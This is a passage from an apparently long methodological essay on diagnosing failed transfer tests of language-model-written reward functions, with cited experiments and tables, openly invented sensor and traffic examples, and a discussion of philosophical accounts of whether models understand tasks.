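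| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

In BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom-N6, the hand-written reward also stayed below 1%, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from its failure there. In DoorKey-8×8, the hand-written reward always worked, so the failure came from the generated programs. In KeyCorridor, the hand-written reward reached only 29.2% but the model's revised programs reached 86.7%, so a low score from one expert's reward is not enough to show that a task is out of reach.

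The experimenter should also train for longer before concluding that the reward caused the failure. For the hopping robot, the simulator's default reward gave an average return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. The hand-written reward and the model's rewards all gave returns between 462 and 525 after a final run of 1,000 episodes, so extra training helped far more than a new reward did.

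In DoorKey-8×8, 50% more training barely changed the one-attempt programs' score (58.3% to 57.9%). In KeyCorridor, it raised their score from 31.2% to 54.8%, so too little training may explain part of the low score there. The crossed variance analysis is consistent with this, since differences between programs accounted for nearly all the variation in DoorKey-8×8 but only an estimated half in KeyCorridor (interval 0% to 90%).

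### Which behaviour does the reward prefer?

For the second check, the experimenter collects perhaps ten recordings of behaviour in the target environment, ranging from very good to useless. These should include an agent that does nothing, one that nearly finishes, and the policy that failed. People rank the recordings by how well they fulfil the written objective, and the generated reward then scores the same recordings without any training.

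The failed policy's recording is the most useful of these. If it earns more reward than a recording that people prefer, training worked and the reward is wrong. If it earns less, the reward ranks the two correctly, but training didn't find the better behaviour. Many ties among the poorer recordings suggest that the reward is too sparse, because a learner earns nothing extra for going from useless to slightly better.

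One of Wang and colleagues' programs for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect it, and succeeded about 5% of the time. Reaching the goal in MiniGrid gives a reward of at most 1, so fifty steps forward gave at least as much. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. When they read through the generated programs, they found two recurring failures, reward flooding and misuse of the interface. Rewards that were too weak were rarer and harder to tell apart from poor training.

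Flooding can be less obvious than this. Another first draft gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. An agent that stood still with the key for 25 steps received as much reward as it would have for opening the door. In the trial run, 29% of attempts succeeded. Three revisions removed the reward for holding the key and made several other changes, and the final policy succeeded 99% of the time.

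Some instructions can lead an agent to idle even when the language model interprets them correctly. In *ROSETTA* (2025), Srivastava, Wang and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on rewards that language models wrote from people's spontaneous comments. A person might say, for example, that the gripper should pause 2 centimetres above a ball and then continue down. The reward function depended only on the current state, so it could not register whether the gripper had already paused. The most successful agents paused above the ball and stayed there. The remedy is to make the reward depend on past states too, as Littman and colleagues did for the slipping agent.

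People's rankings are a better standard for this check than the expert's reward. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) had five models write reward programs for a robot hand that turns objects with its fingers. Each model's best program had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.47 with the human-engineered reward, yet all five produced more rotations in simulation than that reward did.

If the program came from a search in the source, the experimenter should also rank the recordings with its earlier drafts. If an early draft ranks them correctly and the final program doesn't, the search lost something that didn't show up in the source scores, like the difference between the two parcel rewards.

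The same recordings can test the task score, which may be at fault if it ranks them differently than the people did. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* that one person often writes the task description and another writes the code that defines success, so the description and code can conflict. In their system, a separate language model reads both and reconciles them before reward design begins. In a transfer test, this step has to come before anyone finalizes the sentence, because it can carry information from the success code into the task description.

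A bad success measure can also damage a good reward. Wang and colleagues' system warned of "reward hacking" whenever the average reward was high and the success rate was low. The system had no definition of success for its running and hopping robots, so their success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. In response, the model removed useful parts of its reward. Without the false warning, the running robot did slightly better (an average return of 2,215 instead of 2,040) and the hopping robot did slightly worse, but both differences were small enough to be chance.

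### Did the model have the facts it needed?

If the reward is higher for the wrong behaviour, the model may have lacked information. The experimenter completes the interface description so that it gives every variable's name, type, unit and meaning, then has the model write a new set of programs. The description should contain facts and no advice on what to reward.

When Wang and colleagues used a basic prompt, they found programs that confused the numbers for different actions or used data fields the prompt had never mentioned. They then wrote a complete prompt that listed all seven actions, the codes for every object, colour and state, and each available field. With this prompt, every program they evaluated from all three models passed an automatic check for invented fields and invalid action numbers. The earlier errors therefore came from the incomplete description, although they could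 easily have been mistaken for a failure to understand the game.

Haiku's one-attempt programs also did better with the complete prompt, improving from 58.3% to 79.2% in DoorKey-8×8 and from 31.2% to 52.1% in KeyCorridor. But that prompt included advice on reward design, such as avoiding repeated rewards, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the interface description.

*Text2Touch* shows that valid code may not be enough. The simulated hand has more than 70 variables, and models often got their names or types wrong. Field and colleagues therefore listed every variable in the first line of the function the model had to complete, and they report that this greatly reduced code failures. They also tried letting the model set the size of the bonus for success and the penalty for dropping the object, which had previously been fixed. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which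 the hand reached more than one rotation target:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every variable listed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjustable bonus and penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 10 |
| Both changes | 84 | 31 | 28 | 16 | 10 |

Together, the variable list and the ability to adjust the bonus raised GPT-4o's success rate from 0% to 84%, but testing them separately would have suggested that neither mattered. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, the variable list made no difference once they could adjust the bonus. The share of programs that run is also a poor measure of quality. With both changes, 93% of DeepSeek-R1's programs ran, compared with 63% of GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o had by far the higher success rate.

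Sometimes the reward function can't access a fact it needs, and no description of the interface can fix that. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, asked for rewards that would make an agent carry apples and eggs to a sink, each time choosing a different kind of object from the last one. An ordinary reward function took only the current state and action as input, and these didn't include the previous object. When GPT-4o wrote such a function, it often invented a variable for the previous object or guessed it from the agent's location. Qian and colleagues had already found, by training agents on hand-written rewards, that the ordinary form couldn't express the instruction.

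When the reward function had access to the previous subtask, 87.5% of the policies that completed the task followed the instruction perfectly, compared with none before. In a salad-making game, the ordinary reward function could in principle infer which vegetable the agent was chopping, but only from low-level details such as coordinates. Making this information explicit raised the share from 10% to 93%. So a model can fail because a fact is missing or because it is hard to extract.

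Adding information can also hurt performance. In Wang and colleagues' grid worlds, the reward function received short descriptions of events, such as a door opening. Without these descriptions, the success rate in KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%, perhaps because the model had been writing overly specific rules around them. But the difference could be due to chance, since there were only five seeds and the results were very uneven.

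### Did it read the task correctly?

If the model has the facts and its reward still scores the wrong behaviour higher, the model either misread the sentence or made a mistake in the code. The experimenter can describe two outcomes in the target in plain words and ask the model which one meets the goal better. In the patrol domain, for example, the robots might visit every spot once an hour or half the spots every minute. The experimenter should ask each question in several new sessions and switch the order of the outcomes in half of them. If the experiment uses renamed variables, the question should use the new names.

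*ROSETTA* separates reading from coding in more detail. A first model interprets the person's comment, then a second stage plans the reward, and a third writes the code. Robotics experts read the results and scored each stage for how well it kept the meaning, on a scale that goes up to 100. Srivastava and colleagues measured separately whether policies could learn from the reward, and whether the people who had made the comments were happy with the resulting behaviour:

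| | Short tasks (80 comments) | Long tasks (36 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of the comment | 95.7 | 80.0 |
| Plan | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Code | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| Success rate of the policies | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Comments that led to a satisfied person | 84.8% | 88.8% |

The code scored lowest for meaning in the short tasks, and the interpretation scored lowest in the long ones. An experimenter would correct the program in the first case and clarify the comment in the second.

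The success rate can be misleading, because the system writes its own definition of success. When a comment had unusual wording, the system sometimes ignored most of it and returned the previous reward almost unchanged. The policy then succeeded by that reward's definition while doing nothing the person had asked for. When people chose between policies, they picked the one with the highest success rate only 66% of the time.

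A model can also understand the task but make a mistake in the code. In one *ROSETTA* program, the robot had to pick up an apple, but the code placed the target 0.1 units above it. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. The error carried over to the next program, where the gripper never went low enough and the success rate was 0. Questions about outcomes wouldn't reveal such a mistake, but they would show that the model had understood the task and that someone should check the code.

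### Would other people read it the same way?

If the model picks the wrong outcome, the cause may be the wording of the objective. One person in the *ROSETTA* study asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a place next to the bin, instead of picking it up. The policies with high success rates picked it up anyway. The person preferred a policy with a success rate of 0, which pushed the ball gently towards the bin but never got it there. Pushing evidently mattered more to this person than the final position, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the wording didn't make this clear.

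For the last check, several engineers receive exactly what the model received, and each writes down what the terms in the sentence refer to before writing any code. Unlike the expert in the first check, they must not know how the task score works. If they agree with the experimenter's reading, the failure still counts as the model's error. If they disagree with each other, the sentence is ambiguous. If they all agree with the model, the sentence doesn't express what the experimenter meant. If the comparison engineers worked from the same material as the model, as a fair test requires, their notes already contain the result of this check.

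Disagreement among three engineers about what the sentence means is fairly good evidence that it is ambiguous. Agreement is weak evidence that it is clear, because if 30% of engineers would read it differently from the rest, all three would still choose the common reading 34% of the time.

### Does a diagnosis help the model repair its reward?

Wang and colleagues built their system on the idea that writing rewards is largely a matter of debugging. After each trial run, simple rules label the likely problem. A reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% leads to the warning about reward hacking, and if both are below 0.1, the label is weak shaping. The model sees this label, the results of the run and a standing list of common mistakes. To find out which part helps, Wang and colleagues removed the label, then the list as well:

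| What the model received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, list of mistakes and diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

In KeyCorridor, the general list accounts for most of the improvement. The specific diagnosis added 10 points in one environment and 16 in the other, and both intervals include zero. The diagnosis may sometimes do harm, since KeyCorridor's success rate rose from 71% to 100% over three seeds when the system stopped issuing the hacking warning.

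The 86.7% for KeyCorridor is also less reliable than it looks. Wang and colleagues reran their standard set-up several times for other comparisons, with three to five seeds each, and the averages from those reruns ranged from 35% to 71%.

Their strictest test gave the model the complete interface description and the list of mistakes from the start. Each pair of runs began with the same program and used the same training seed, and the only difference was whether the model could revise the program after trial runs. There were ten pairs for each row:

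| Model | Environment | No revision | With revision | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
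| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

With six comparisons, one may look significant by chance, so Wang and colleagues applied a stricter threshold, and no difference passed it. The experiment was too small to settle whether revision helps. For Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, revision helped in four pairs and changed nothing in the other six. With only four changes, the test they used can't give a *p*-value below 0.125, however large the improvements are, and correcting for six comparisons raises that to 0.75.

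They also compared diagnosis with a small search that used the same number of model calls and training episodes. In the search, Haiku wrote two programs, revised the better one twice using only the results, and kept the best. The search averaged 98.4% in DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% in KeyCorridor, while diagnosis averaged 94.6% and 46.5%, but these differences could also be due to chance.

A higher score after a fix doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, because another attempt without the fix might have improved the score just as much. The experimenter should compare programs written after the fix with an equal number of new programs written from the original prompt.

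### Diagnosing the sensor network

All results for the sensor and traffic examples are invented. In the sensor domain, the bare task reward scored 60, the expert 75 and the generated reward 61. The expert's score shows that a better reward was possible within the budget. Training on the generated reward for three times as long raised its score only to 62, so too little training is unlikely to be the cause.

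People then rank ten recordings, which gives 45 pairs. The generated program adds a bonus to the bare task reward, and the experimenter scores the recordings by this bonus alone. These scores match the human ranking in 24 pairs and tie in the other 21, because seven recordings get no bonus.

The code gives no bonus until the sensors cover 90% of the area, and then gives a larger bonus for greater coverage and less overlap. This is a sensible reading of the sentence, but none of the first 1,000 training episodes reaches 90%. The bonus therefore has no effect on learning, so the score is almost the same as with the task reward alone.

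To confirm this, an engineer adds potential-based shaping that increases with the share of the area covered. Such shaping can't change which behaviour is best, so it tests whether the program had the right goal and only lacked guidance. The score rises to 73, a recovered share of 0.87. The transfer failed because the reward, though correct, was too sparse to learn from. The result of the transfer test remains 0.07, since a person supplied the shaping.

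### Diagnosing the traffic reward

In the traffic domain, the agents are vehicles that have to serve a set of destinations. The task score counts a destination as covered when a vehicle reaches it, and counts a second vehicle there as redundant. The bare task reward scored 40, the expert 65 and the generated reward 35, and longer training doesn't help.

This time the ranking reveals a problem. The judges agree on 36 of the 45 pairs of recordings, and the generated reward ranks 17 of these in the opposite order. It gives its highest total to the failed policy, in which vehicles take long detours to avoid each other, so training did optimize the reward. The reward code applies a penalty whenever two vehicles use the same road. Most of the judges' disagreements also involve vehicles that share roads, which is an early sign that the sentence may be unclear.

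The experimenter next adds to the description that each road can carry many vehicles without slowing them down. Ten new programs average 36, and nine of them still penalise shared roads, so missing information doesn't seem to be the cause.

In the fourth check, the model chooses which of two outcomes has less redundancy. In one, two vehicles share a main road on the way to different destinations. In the other, they take separate roads to the same destination. The model chooses the separate roads in nine of ten sessions. Its code therefore matches its interpretation of redundancy, which differs from the definition behind the task score.

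The expert knew how the task score defines redundancy, so the expert's success doesn't show that the sentence is clear. Three new engineers receive only the sentence and the code. Two also penalise shared roads, and their rewards score 36 and 38. The third penalises repeat visits to a destination and scores 64.

The experimenter finally replaces "redundancy" with "visits to a destination that another vehicle has already served". Ten programs written from the new sentence average 62, while ten more from the old one average 35. The low score came from an ambiguous sentence, which the model had interpreted the way most of the engineers did.

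## What a pass or a failure says about understanding

Su and colleagues infer understanding from Eureka's success, and they would take a failed transfer across domains as a sign that this understanding doesn't generalise. Both results can have other explanations. In the invented traffic example, the score was low because a word was ambiguous. A good reward is also weak evidence of understanding if the model remembered it or a long search produced it. What we can conclude about understanding depends on which other explanations the experiment has ruled out, and on what people mean by "understanding".

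### Three claims behind one word

Someone who says that a model understands a task may be making any of these claims:

- *Tracking.* The model's outputs follow the meaning of the task when the wording, names, rules or environment change. If "open" becomes "close", the reward changes too. If only the variable names change, it stays the same.
- *Representation.* Something inside the model stands for what the sentence asks, and the model uses it to write the reward.
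- *Full understanding.* The model understands the sentence as a person does, which on many accounts requires some experience of what the words refer to.

Transfer tests measure tracking directly but provide less evidence about representation, because a model could get the right outputs from separate habits for warehouses, sensors and roads. That explanation becomes less plausible as the changes become more varied, but settling the question requires looking inside the model. For example, researchers could compare the model's internal activity when "redundancy" means overlapping ranges with its activity when the word means repeat visits. They could then replace one pattern of activity with the other and see whether the reward program changes to match.

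A model may encode a distinction that its answers don't show. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 language models, two psychology experiments in which people list the properties they associate with abstract concepts. The models mentioned internal states too rarely, and their answers correlated poorly with people's but well with each other's. Larger models did no better. Yet the models did reasonably well when rating concepts by category, and two of them had internal features that responded selectively to those categories. However, a feature that responds to a category may play no part in producing the answer. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* concludes that the dispute over understanding needs evidence about both behaviour and the representations that guide it.

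Failing a transfer test can be stronger evidence against full understanding than passing is for it. A person who understood the coverage sentence and knew the patrol domain could say what counts as coverage there, so a model that persistently can't probably lacks full understanding. A pass is weaker evidence because people who deny that models understand often accept that they behave well.

### Form and meaning

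*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument against understanding in language models. It argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. On this account, meaning connects words to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends, and text contains only the words.

They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can pose as one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear and can't give a useful answer.

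"Climbing towards NLU" imagines an octopus that learns to imitate two people's messages without ever seeing what they refer to, then fails when one of them asks for help fending off a bear. The bear is in effect a transfer test. The argument implies that a system trained only on text will fail when a new situation requires more than the text provided. If a model kept succeeding in domains unlike anything in its training data, that would count against this prediction, but it wouldn't refute the paper's definition of meaning. Someone who holds that text can never yield meaning would still say that the model had only become better at imitating language without understanding it.

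It is also unclear how well Bender and Koller's argument fits the models that write rewards today. Many have trained on images and the results of running code as well as text. In a transfer test, they also receive the target environment's code, which specifies what each action does. A model that connects "redundancy" to a variable in that code connects a word to something outside the sentence, although a defender of the argument could reply that code, like text, is only form.

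Another sceptical paper, *Language writ large*, argues that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that lets people connect words to things in the world. It suggests that some of the models' apparent depth may come from constraints inherent in language at a large scale. By contrast, *Symbols and grounding in large language models* responds to the objections that language models lack grounding and symbolic structure, and argues that they can be plausible models of how people understand language.

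*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that models are often right. It counts a model's output as sound if a person could have reached it by consulting reliable content, but credits the output's grounding to the people who made that content. This account explains success on a public benchmark well, but it is harder to apply to a new simulator with altered rules, because no existing text gives the right reward for it. One could say that the reward still follows from general knowledge and the simulator's code, but an engineer would arrive at it the same way.

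### Understanding as flexible use

Functional accounts equate understanding with what a system can do. *The Singleton Fallacy* argues that critics wrongly treat understanding as one uniform thing. Language models learn a structural kind, from how expressions relate to each other, and the paper finds no theoretical reason not to count this as understanding. It puts the burden of proof on the critics and asks for ways to verify or falsify each position. A transfer test with a pass mark fixed in advance would be well suited to that purpose.

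*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the embodiment, continuous learning and stable internal state that humanlike understanding would need. It recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. On this view, an engineer mostly needs to know about tracking, which is separate from full understanding.

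*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who infer from failures on certain tasks that a model completely lacks the ability behind them. That inference works only if the ability is all or nothing, and people have such abilities to different degrees. If understanding is a matter of degree, a model that handles patrols and sensors but not traffic may have a limited grasp of coverage rather than none.

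*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models can do many reasoning tasks by imitating how people reason, without understanding, though the results remain brittle and prone to common-sense errors. If so, success on a fixed set of tasks isn't enough to show understanding, which is a problem for functional accounts. A functionalist can answer that brittleness is itself a kind of behaviour, so a wide enough range of tests should reveal it. The disagreement is then partly a practical one about how many unfamiliar changes a model must handle before it's no longer fair to call it brittle.

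*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey that asked natural language processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer's main example of a misleading success is BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of arguments. Given an argument, the model had to choose which of two statements was consistent with it. Researchers then found that words in the statements such as "not" helped predict the answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to roughly chance. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that tests for much larger models may contain cues too subtle for people to notice. In reward writing,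 an informative variable name could be such a cue.

In their view, human understanding relies on concepts, including causal models that let people predict, generalise and explain from little data. But they leave open whether enormous systems of correlations might produce equivalent abilities, and they ask whether it would still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts. A reward writer can call a correlation a shortcut if the reward fails when the correlation breaks but the task stays the same. A correlation that holds in every environment where the written objective applies is hard to distinguish from knowledge of the task.

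### Failures that hide an ability

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when tested. For example, babies' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but in experiments they stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, so they apparently expected things to fall.

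The distinction can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to talk, but that could be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. A transfer test can use all three. A newly written environment prevents both the model and the engineers from relying on a remembered solution. If the model can't run its code before submitting it, the engineers shouldn't run theirs. The model and the engineers can also receive the same facts in different forms, because a format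 that suits people may hinder a model, as the random-string labels did in the door game.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how the answer format can hide competence. A base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer a test in the required form, yet assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. The book also notes that people often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, earlier research showed that a task's extra demands can mask a model's abilities.

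A defender can excuse every failure as a problem of performance. Anyone who offers this excuse should therefore name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. If the model supposedly failed because it had no information about the simulator's units, a complete description of the interface should fix the reward, and the excuse fails if the reward is still wrong. Firestone discusses a case where such excuses fail, in which nine image-recognition networks scored at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither human limits nor the choice of answers could explain the gap between the networks and people, so he accepts it as a real difference.

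Researchers can also expect too much of a model. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation* for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. In the traffic example, the experimenter would have made this mistake without the three new engineers as a comparison, and would have marked the model wrong for a reading that two of the three shared.

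### Defining a concept without being able to use it

To diagnose a failed transfer, the experimenter asks the model which of two outcomes fulfils the sentence. A right answer from a person would be good evidence of understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, question whether we can interpret a model's answers the same way.

They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of it. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People's misunderstandings are limited in number and follow patterns. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the error. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*. If S is a keystone and F_h is the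 set of human interpretations, then

if *f* ∈ F_h and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in S, then *f* = *f*\*.

The rule holds only for interpretations in F_h. A model whose interpretations lie outside that set could answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. This is called *potemkin understanding*, after the fake Potemkin villages.

To measure it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the same concepts by classifying examples, generating new ones under certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these answers that were wrong when the model had defined the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the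 researchers doubled the rate so that 1 means chance:

| Task | Potemkin rate | Range across models | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

They also tested whether the models' judgements were consistent with their own output. A model generated an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own text in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 0.03. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The average potemkin rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, or 31% of judgements. o3-mini's rate was 0.66, higher than GPT-4o's 0.46, so reasoning did not reliably help.

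*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't show understanding even in people. It also criticises the lack of a human baseline and the doubled rates. The post's correction goes too far, because it halves all three columns, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the classification figures. Its author still regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people's error rates would be lower.

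The missing human baseline is the most serious of these problems. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but some of the material was harder to judge. For the psychological biases, they used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists labelled the posts. Without scores from other people, we can't tell how many of the models' errors on these posts were reasonable disagreements with the labels.

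To address the concern about definitions, they tried keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

The rate from the self-graded test is presented as a lower bound because any disagreement between an answer and its grading is taken to reveal a misunderstanding in one or the other. Firestone's distinction casts doubt on this, since a careless slip would also count as a misunderstanding. The models in the main test also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

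Even with these weaknesses, the results are a good reason not to rely on a model's stated interpretation alone. A model might correctly explain what coverage means for patrol robots and then write a reward for something else. The mismatch could be a potemkin or an ordinary programming error, such as the misplaced target in one of the *ROSETTA* programs. The self-agreement test can help distinguish the two. In a new session, the experimenter shows the model its own program and the task sentence, and asks whether the program rewards what the sentence describes. The experimenter should include some deliberately wrong programs, because otherwise a model that always answers yes would appear consistent. If the model spots its mistake, a programming error is more likely. If it repeatedly approves the wrong program, its grasp of the sentence is in doubt.

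A model's broad knowledge can also hide problems with the task sentence. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions of technical terms and asked models to find the faulty ones. All the models missed the same 69 faulty definitions, 62 of which had lost part of their structure, such as the words "between the user and the system". Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one other model rejected. The paper suggests that the reasoning models filled the gaps from what they already knew. A reward writer that does this could cope well with an incomplete task sentence but might never reveal that it was incomplete.

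### Whether the test measures understanding

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Su and colleagues' experiment uses a task score to measure semantic understanding, but the score also depends on the training algorithm, the simulator, the baseline and possibly a search. A valid test needs evidence that the score changes with the model's understanding of the sentence and not with one of these other factors.

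Experimenters can unintentionally bias a test towards the result they expect. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) examines models that restore readable names to code recovered from compiled programs. The researchers wrote the unfamiliar functions themselves and expected the models to struggle with them. They acknowledge that they may have unintentionally written functions whose names were hard to guess. They recommend having someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the test items, and suggest asking readers who haven't seen the original names to guess them from the functions' behaviour. In a transfer test, the altered rules and neutral definitions need the same precautions, because an experimenter who expects a failure may write confusing ones.

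A single score also combines different kinds of errors. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics test that wasn't publicly available when GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models took it, so they couldn't have memorised the questions. The researchers sorted the errors into misread images, misapplied physics, and final answers that didn't match the model's reasoning. In a transfer test, misinterpreting a sentence is clearer evidence that a model lacks understanding than misreading the environment or making a mistake in the code.

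### How far one result should change an opinion

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's opinion. In the following illustration, the probabilities are invented and "understands" means only that the model tracks the task. Someone starts undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that the model understands. Suppose that a model that understands would still fail the transfer test with probability 0.4, because of sparse rewards, missing facts and similar problems, while one that doesn't would fail with probability 0.8. After a failure, the probability of understanding is

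(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33.

This is a fairly small change for what looks like a clear negative result. If controls rule out most other causes of failure, so that a model that understands would fail with a probability of only 0.05, the same failure lowers the probability that the model understands to 0.06.

If a model that understands the objective passes with probability 0.6 and one that doesn't passes with probability 0.2, a pass raises the probability that the model understands from 0.5 to 0.75. But a model that could have remembered a published reward is more likely to pass without understanding. If that raises the 0.2 to 0.5, a pass raises the probability that the model understands only to about 0.55.

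| Test | Pass with understanding | Pass without | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Other causes of failure ruled out | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Recall possible | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Other causes and most shortcuts ruled out | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Recall also makes a failure less informative. If a model without understanding has a 50% chance of passing from memory, a failure lowers the probability that the model understands only to 0.44. Checking for recall is therefore worthwhile even for someone who expects the model to fail.

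People who start with different opinions can reasonably disagree about the same result. Someone who starts at a probability of 0.1 should move to 0.25 after a pass without controls, or to 0.68 after a pass with the strictest controls. Someone who starts at 0, perhaps because they think that training on text rules out understanding by definition, will stay there whatever the result.

Several independent results can be much stronger evidence than one. Two independent passes without controls would raise the undecided person's figure to 0.9. But if the model remembered rewards for both benchmarks, both passes have the same explanation and the second adds little. Similarly, failures in three domains add little beyond the first if one ambiguous word in the shared sentence caused them all.

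### What strong evidence would look like

Strong evidence for tracking would come from the model's first drafts of a reward, written before any feedback from the target's task score. The model would write working rewards from one sentence in several structurally different domains, at least some of them newly built, and would still do so when the names were neutral but defined and the rules were altered. Paraphrasing the sentence would change the results no more than repeating the same prompt, and reversing the goal would reverse the reward. The model's stated interpretations would match those of people who hadn't seen its answers. Recall, familiar names or luck could each explain part of this pattern, but it is hard to see how they could explain all of it.

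When a model fails, a persistent misreading matters much more than a low score. Suppose an expert's reward works in the target environment, and several engineers interpret the sentence the same way and also succeed. Suppose too that the model has a complete description of the interface but still chooses the wrong outcome, in many sessions and with differently worded questions, and that its reward stays the same when the goal is reversed, or contains a number from a benchmark that the experimenter has since changed. Such a model isn't tracking the task in that domain, and it would be reasonable to doubt whether it understands the sentence in other domains.

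Eureka's results fit neither pattern. It used public benchmarks and familiar names, and repeatedly selected candidates by task score, so a model that understood little of the sentences might also have done well.

### One model, one prompt, one interface

These conclusions apply first to the model tested. Models differ widely on the same task. When Le and colleagues removed the names from whole classes of code, GPT-4o's score for summaries fell more than twice as far as DeepSeek V3's. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence about language models in general, and the model's next version may behave differently.

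The prompt also matters. The decompiled-code experiment used two models with one prompt each, and the researchers say it can't show how much another prompt would have changed the results. They ran each model at its lowest reasoning effort, so they also can't say how more reasoning would have affected the results. In a transfer test, trying three or four prompts written by different people would give at least a rough idea of how much the results vary with the prompt.

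The interface includes everything the model can use while it writes the reward. A model that can run its code, inspect the simulator and read error messages may correct a misreading that it would miss in a single reply. Results from one setup therefore may not hold in the other.

If a model repeatedly passes a well-controlled test with one good prompt, it can track the task, and failures with other prompts suggest that the ability is unreliable. If it fails with one prompt, a better prompt may still reveal the ability. A user who plans to write one sentence and train robots on the result needs to know how often ordinary prompts work. A researcher asking whether the model can interpret "coverage" at all should look for the best prompt.
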